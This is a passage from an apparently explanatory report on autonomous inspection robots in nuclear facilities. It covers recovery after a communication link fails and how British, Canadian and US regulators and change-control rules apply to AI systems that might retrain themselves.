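These results suggest that a robot in a nuclear building should return towards the last point of good contact rather than wait where the link failed. As under an ice shelf, the outward route is known to be clear, and the robot may need to go back only a few metres. It should keep a simple record of its route and retrace it using an approved controller that the learner cannot change. The rule needs an exception for a snagged cable, since driving back might tighten the snag.

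The competition provides weaker evidence about long missions and no evidence about continual learning. Runs lasted no more than an hour, and the object detectors were fully trained beforehand. Before the final, the winners rejected software changes that might have fixed known problems because they had no time to test them thoroughly. A robot that updated its own model while out of contact would be making that kind of change without its team's involvement.

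### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to judge an AI system by how much autonomy it has and how serious the consequences would be if it failed. A program that sorts inspection photographs for a person to check therefore needs less protection than one that moves fuel.

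The regulators acknowledge that it is hard to quantify the chance that an AI component will fail. They recommend designing the rest of the system so that such a failure does not cause unacceptable harm, for example by adding independent conventional safeguards. They also want operators to keep monitoring a model in use, because its performance can decline as conditions change. Until the nuclear industry has specific standards for AI, they treat existing nuclear standards as the starting point.

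Unlike the US medical device rules, these principles don't include a procedure for approving a model's future changes in advance. Existing nuclear rules do, however, cover changes to plant. British site licences require operators to control any modification that might affect safety and to classify it by its importance to safety. In the United States, a reactor's operator may make some changes without prior approval if a written evaluation shows, among other things, that they could not cause a malfunction with a result nobody has analysed.

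Many inspection robots would fall outside the American rule, but its test would be hard for a learning machine to meet. If a robot were to retrain itself while out of contact, its operator would have to show in advance that no version permitted by the change envelope could produce such a malfunction. This is much easier to show if a separate, fixed system limits what the robot can do.
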